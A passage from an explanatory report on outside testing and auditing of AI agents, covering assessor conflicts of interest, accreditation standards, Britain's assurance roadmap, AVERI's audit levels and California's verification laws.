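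On average, 200 retailers get the warning either way. Using different methods helps because it ensures that some testing firm finds the weakness and can then warn the other 800. Different methods are much less useful if testing firms don't share what they find.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, offers a good way to decide what to share. It concerns the most capable models and dangers such as biological weapons, but its categories also work for a refund agent. In a confirmation assessment, an outsider checks the developer's own tests and conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider examines the same safety claims with different methods, including attacks the outsider chooses. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a specialist in forged documents.

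An assessor can confirm a result by rerunning the test, reviewing whether its design measures the right thing, or examining whether the conclusions follow from the results. The forum notes that assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The refund agent's 0.3% is a good candidate for rerunning because its interval crosses the 0.5% limit.

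A rerun can reveal programming errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of the instructions, but not a fault in the test's design. Ten firms could repeat the refund test perfectly and all miss forgeries good enough to fool the staff who set the right answers. A review of the method could find that problem without running any requests. But the forum points out that such a review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs, like the faulty answer extraction that lowered Singapore's score in the maths exercise.

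Everyone should use the same description of the system, definition of failure, counting rules, report format and core performance evaluation, so that results are comparable. The core evaluation should still draw new requests each time. Testers should be free to choose their own attacks, forged documents and ways of breaking connected software, as long as they report what they tried.

The right balance also depends on the stakes. The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, and that models close to them may also need robustness testing. If a retailer's agent can lose at most $100,000 before staff step in, its insurer might accept the core evaluation and a check of the daily cap. For an agent that can approve $50,000 loans, the insurer should want a different outside team to attack it each year.

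### Could test results be used against a policyholder?

A fuller record also gives an insurer more evidence it could use to dispute a claim. Suppose a thorough test costs the retailer $20,000, prevents $25,000 of expected losses and earns a $5,000 discount on its premium, for a net gain of $10,000. If the retailer thinks there is a 2% chance that the insurer will later use the report to refuse a $1 million claim, that risk costs it $20,000 on average, and it is better off not testing.

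This fear is reasonable, and a similar one has already left gaps in cyber insurers' claims records. The policy can reduce the fear by allowing the insurer to use the test record to set the price and check agreed conditions, but not to refuse a claim because of a weakness the retailer disclosed before the policy began. If that reduced the chance of a refused claim to 0.5%, the test would be worth buying again.

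The insurer would still need protection against customers who hide findings or remove controls. If the retailer raised its daily cap from $50,000 to $500,000 without telling anyone, a two-day fraud could cost $1 million when the insurer had priced for $100,000. The record would help settle that dispute, and an honest retailer could use it to prove that it had told the insurer about the leaked address and the 11 attempted payments.

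AIUC recommends keeping one consistent body of evidence and giving different readers different amounts of detail. The retailer could give the underwriter the failure counts, limits and open findings, and let the auditor inspect the full conversations on the retailer's own systems. AIUC also warns that storing a model's written reasoning can create privacy and legal-privilege risks. If the agent wrote "this receipt looks fake, but the customer is upset" before paying, that sentence could seriously damage the retailer's case in court. This is another reason to rely on logs of the agent's actions instead.

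An agreement with the insurer doesn't bind an injured customer who sues the retailer, and it generally can't stop a court from ordering the retailer to hand over a relevant report. Routing the test through lawyers might keep the results confidential, but sharing them with an underwriter could weaken that protection. The retailer's best defence is to fix the problems the test finds and retest, because a leak found in May looks far better in court if a June retest shows it was fixed.

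## Who should check the assessors?

A shared specification can require 500 attempts to get an unauthorised payment out of the refund agent, but it is hard to specify how good those attempts must be. One testing firm might spend three weeks on them with a former fraud investigator, while another has a language model reword the same request 500 times. Both could follow the specification and find nothing. If a third firm finds a weakness but leaves it out of its report because the retailer is a good customer, an underwriter could receive nearly identical reports from all three.

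Somebody has to check that assessors are skilled and honest. Honesty is harder to check, because the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor.

### When the assessed company pays

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

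For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. With these changes, auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But the auditors already knew how to measure emissions, so a better measuring standard would not have solved the problem.

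An AI testing firm could face the same pressure without anybody offering a bribe. Suppose it earns $40,000 a year from the retailer and hopes to keep the work for five years. It finds a serious weakness in the refund agent and thinks that reporting it would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the firm 0.3 × $200,000, or $60,000. If somebody rechecks 5% of its reports, always finds what it hid, and the scandal costs it $500,000 in business, dishonesty costs only $25,000 on average. In purely financial terms, honesty pays if:

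chance of a recheck × cost of being caught > added chance of losing the client × value of the client

Rechecking 15% of reports would raise the expected cost of dishonesty to $75,000, which is enough to make honesty the better choice.

Rechecks may work less well for AI systems than for chimneys. Singapore and South Korea got very different results from the same models, though neither cheated, so a disagreement between two testers is weak evidence that one was dishonest. To recheck a result, the second tester would need the same version of the system and the first tester's full logs.

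The usual vocabulary makes the conflict of interest easy to overlook. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an assessor can be an independent third party even if the provider pays it. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess, and call a hired auditor a second party. By that definition, much of the assurance sold as third-party is second-party.

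### Accreditation and its standards

Accreditation is the established way to check assessors' competence. UKAS and its counterparts abroad accredit assessors against ISO/IEC standards and also review one another. The standard used depends on the kind of assessment.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What it would mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Competent, impartial audits of how the retailer is run |
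| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who also understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A certificate for the agent itself, from a certifier that hasn't also advised the retailer on it |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A valid test method, a statement of uncertainty where it matters, and comparisons with other laboratories where possible |

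ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, because ordinary auditing skill isn't enough. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that these audits call for technical, auditing, ethical, legal and industry knowledge that one person wouldn't normally have, so the certifier needs a team. The standard also covers independence and confidentiality.

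Accreditation is most developed for management systems, the focus of UKAS's work on AI. For tests of the agent itself, ISO/IEC 17065 and 17025 set general rules but don't specify a test method. An accreditation body accredits a laboratory for particular kinds of work, so someone must first write down a method and show that it gives sound results. In chemistry, an organiser can send the same water sample to 20 laboratories and see which ones measure the lead correctly. AI testing has no widely accepted equivalent of that sample. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) reports that Britain's National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to strengthen the underlying science.

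An accreditation body could make its own sample by planting ten faults in a copy of the refund agent and requiring each laboratory to find at least eight. A good laboratory, with a 90% chance of finding each fault, would pass 93% of the time. A mediocre one, with a 60% chance, would still pass about 17% of the time. With 30 faults and a pass mark of 24, the good laboratory would pass 97% of the time and the mediocre one less than 2%. The accreditation body would have to change the faults each time, or laboratories would learn them. The exercise also wouldn't test honesty, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested has good reason to report everything it finds.

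### Britain's roadmap

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying their processes, and accrediting their firms. The main drawback of accreditation, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, is that it depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

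The government started with the assessors themselves, committing to a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, a framework of the skills it needs, and a fund for new assurance techniques. The consortium started in June 2026 under BCS, the British professional body for computing. Its first-year tasks include a code of ethics and the skills framework, which techUK calls building blocks for a future certification scheme. The code will be voluntary, so a tester who hid a weakness in the refund agent could decline to sign it.

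The Starmer government, which wrote the roadmap, left office in 2026, but the policy seems to have survived. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, was still minister for AI in October 2026, and on 30 November Buckley described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". Buckley is a participant, working for techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The account is good evidence that the work continues, but not that the new government has promised any more money for it.

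The designers of a future scheme will have to decide how strict its requirements for assessors should be. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, warned that overly strict requirements would stifle new firms, which may have more effective techniques. For example, requiring ten years' experience of auditing AI agents would exclude everybody, whereas requiring assessors to find 24 out of 30 planted faults would let a two-year-old company prove itself.

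In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the government's AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and government purchasing would then give those firms customers. This could produce a useful list of competent assessors faster than creating a new profession would, though they accept that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

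Their article also shows how a public body can depend on the companies it tests. The institute has no commercial reason to please developers, but it has no legal power to make them share their models, so it can only test what they give it. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

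### Certifying people

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or know about AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. They broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and who should issue the certificates.

Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in modules, because those who work in finance need different knowledge from those who work on social media. The refund agent might need one person certified in attacking AI agents and another who knows payments and consumer law. This makes sense, but a buyer would have to know which modules matter, and a tester with an irrelevant certificate could look as qualified as one with a relevant certificate.

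The study's 15 interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, and it did not test whether certified assessors find more faults. Some interviewees doubted that certification would make practice consistent enough to improve it. Their doubts were reasonable, because an assessment also depends on how much time and access the assessor has.

Certifying individuals has one advantage over accrediting firms. If a professional body can strike off a tester who conceals findings, that tester has a personal reason to resist pressure from a client or employer. This works only if the body investigates complaints and if buyers insist on certified testers, so that someone who loses the certificate can't carry on working.

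### AVERI's assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, proposes grading each audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with more than 30 other researchers, proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential information at the companies that develop the most capable models. The auditors would examine a company's safety decisions, information security and internal use of AI, as well as its public products.

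The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general. That is a modest start, because AAL-1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing with restricted access, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

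Levels would let readers such as underwriters see immediately how much access each report was based on and weigh its findings accordingly.

But a level describes how deeply the auditor could look, and is little evidence that the auditor looked competently or reported honestly. Access to the chimneys did not ensure that the auditors in Gujarat reported honestly. Higher levels would also require more skilled people, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) already identifies finding enough qualified auditors as a difficulty. The levels would be most useful alongside accreditation for outside auditors, which Trout and colleagues (including Brundage) also want the industry to build.

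AVERI has to manage its own funding conflicts. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies and from AIUC, which itself accredits auditors. Donations create less direct pressure than audit fees, but an institute that helps define a good audit should still be careful about who funds it.

### California's independent verification organisations

The legal protection proposed in California's SB 813 became weaker with each draft. An early draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given a developer with independent approval a defence against an injured customer's claim. A later draft only required the court to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the customer could show otherwise.

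Neither protection survived in the bill Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to the customer, whose lawyer can ask what the auditor tested. It also removes much of the original incentive to get an audit, since the law doesn't require one.

The law creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest. The agency must also try to let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements.

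The assessed company may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The retailer couldn't, for example, pay $40,000 for a pass and nothing for a fail. The tester still has reason to fear losing next year's contract, because the retailer can choose someone more lenient.

The final law also defines a "covered" audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A July draft had included assessments of whether AI systems exceeded minimum requirements and achieved demonstrable results. A verification organisation may still measure such results, but a buyer can't assume that a covered audit includes a failure rate.

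A companion law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct covered audits in California from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must turn down audits where a financial or business interest would probably impair their independence, and members of the public can report misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could still work on it while hoping for a job offer soon after it ends.

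Legislators had tried several times to require audits first and deal with auditors later. Business groups objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no established procedures or rules of conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) attributes the failure of those attempts mainly to this lack of a framework. Miranda Bogen, a co-author of *Going pro?*, told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

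Building the profession before requiring audits is sensible but slow. At the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete will grow more than a hundredfold between the signing of AB 1405 and the start of compulsory registration.

Other places are moving towards compulsory audits. The committee's July 2026 analysis described an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require annual independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The legislature had passed it, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. A discussion draft in Congress would have federally licensed verification organisations check large frontier developers twice a year. Ohio had a proposal for similar organisations, and Connecticut had a proposal for a pilot. The trade association TechNet warned that developers could end up with several incompatible sets of best practices.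 That criticism is fair for separate state standards, but weaker for a state register that accepts the same evidence as other states.

### Private, public or mixed control

| | Private control | Public control | Mixed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AIUC accredits auditors for its own standard | Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself | UKAS accredits private certifiers; California approves private verifiers |
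| Competence | Can pay for specialists, but may judge them by its own method | Can attract strong staff, though on lower salaries | Uses private skills, if officials can recognise them |
| Speed | Can revise requirements every quarter | Depends on budgets, and on new laws if it needs more power | Slow to set up, faster once running |
| Independence | Weak where the assessed company chooses and pays | Free of client fees, but may depend on developers for access | Depends on who selects and pays the assessor |
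| Risk of capture | Customers who want an easy pass | Politicians, and companies that control access | Assessors and developers who help write the criteria |

Private control is best suited to tests that change quickly, but the same company may profit both from standards that look strict and from keeping customers satisfied, as in AIUC's case. Public control removes the fees, but governments are unlikely to have the staff to test every refund agent. They could more realistically test a few widely used models and recheck a sample of private assessments.

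Mixed public and private control has the widest reach, but it can give official approval to decisions shaped by private conflicts of interest. California's SB 813, whose sponsor had hoped to become an approved assessor, requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology but also have an interest in criteria their employers can meet. The state must publish the criteria, which helps outsiders notice if the engineers make them too easy.

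The most promising mixed arrangement would, as in Gujarat, stop companies from choosing their own assessors. Anthropic has suggested pooled or government funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. For refund agents, 100 retailers could each pay $46,000 into a fund that assigns accredited testers at random. The fund would spend $4 million on 100 assessments at $40,000 each and the remaining $600,000 on rechecking 15 of them. Testers would no longer lose a client by reporting a weakness, and each assessment would have a 15% chance of a recheck that could expose a hidden one.

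Random assignment would have drawbacks. A retailer with an unusual system might get a tester who doesn't understand it, so the fund would need separate lists of specialists. Companies would also have to share secrets with testers they hadn't chosen. A retailer that expected a bad result could stay out of a voluntary fund and hire a friendlier tester, whereas plants in Gujarat had a legal duty to be audited. Without such a duty, the pressure to join would have to come from large customers, or from insurers that refused to give a discount for a test the retailer had arranged itself.
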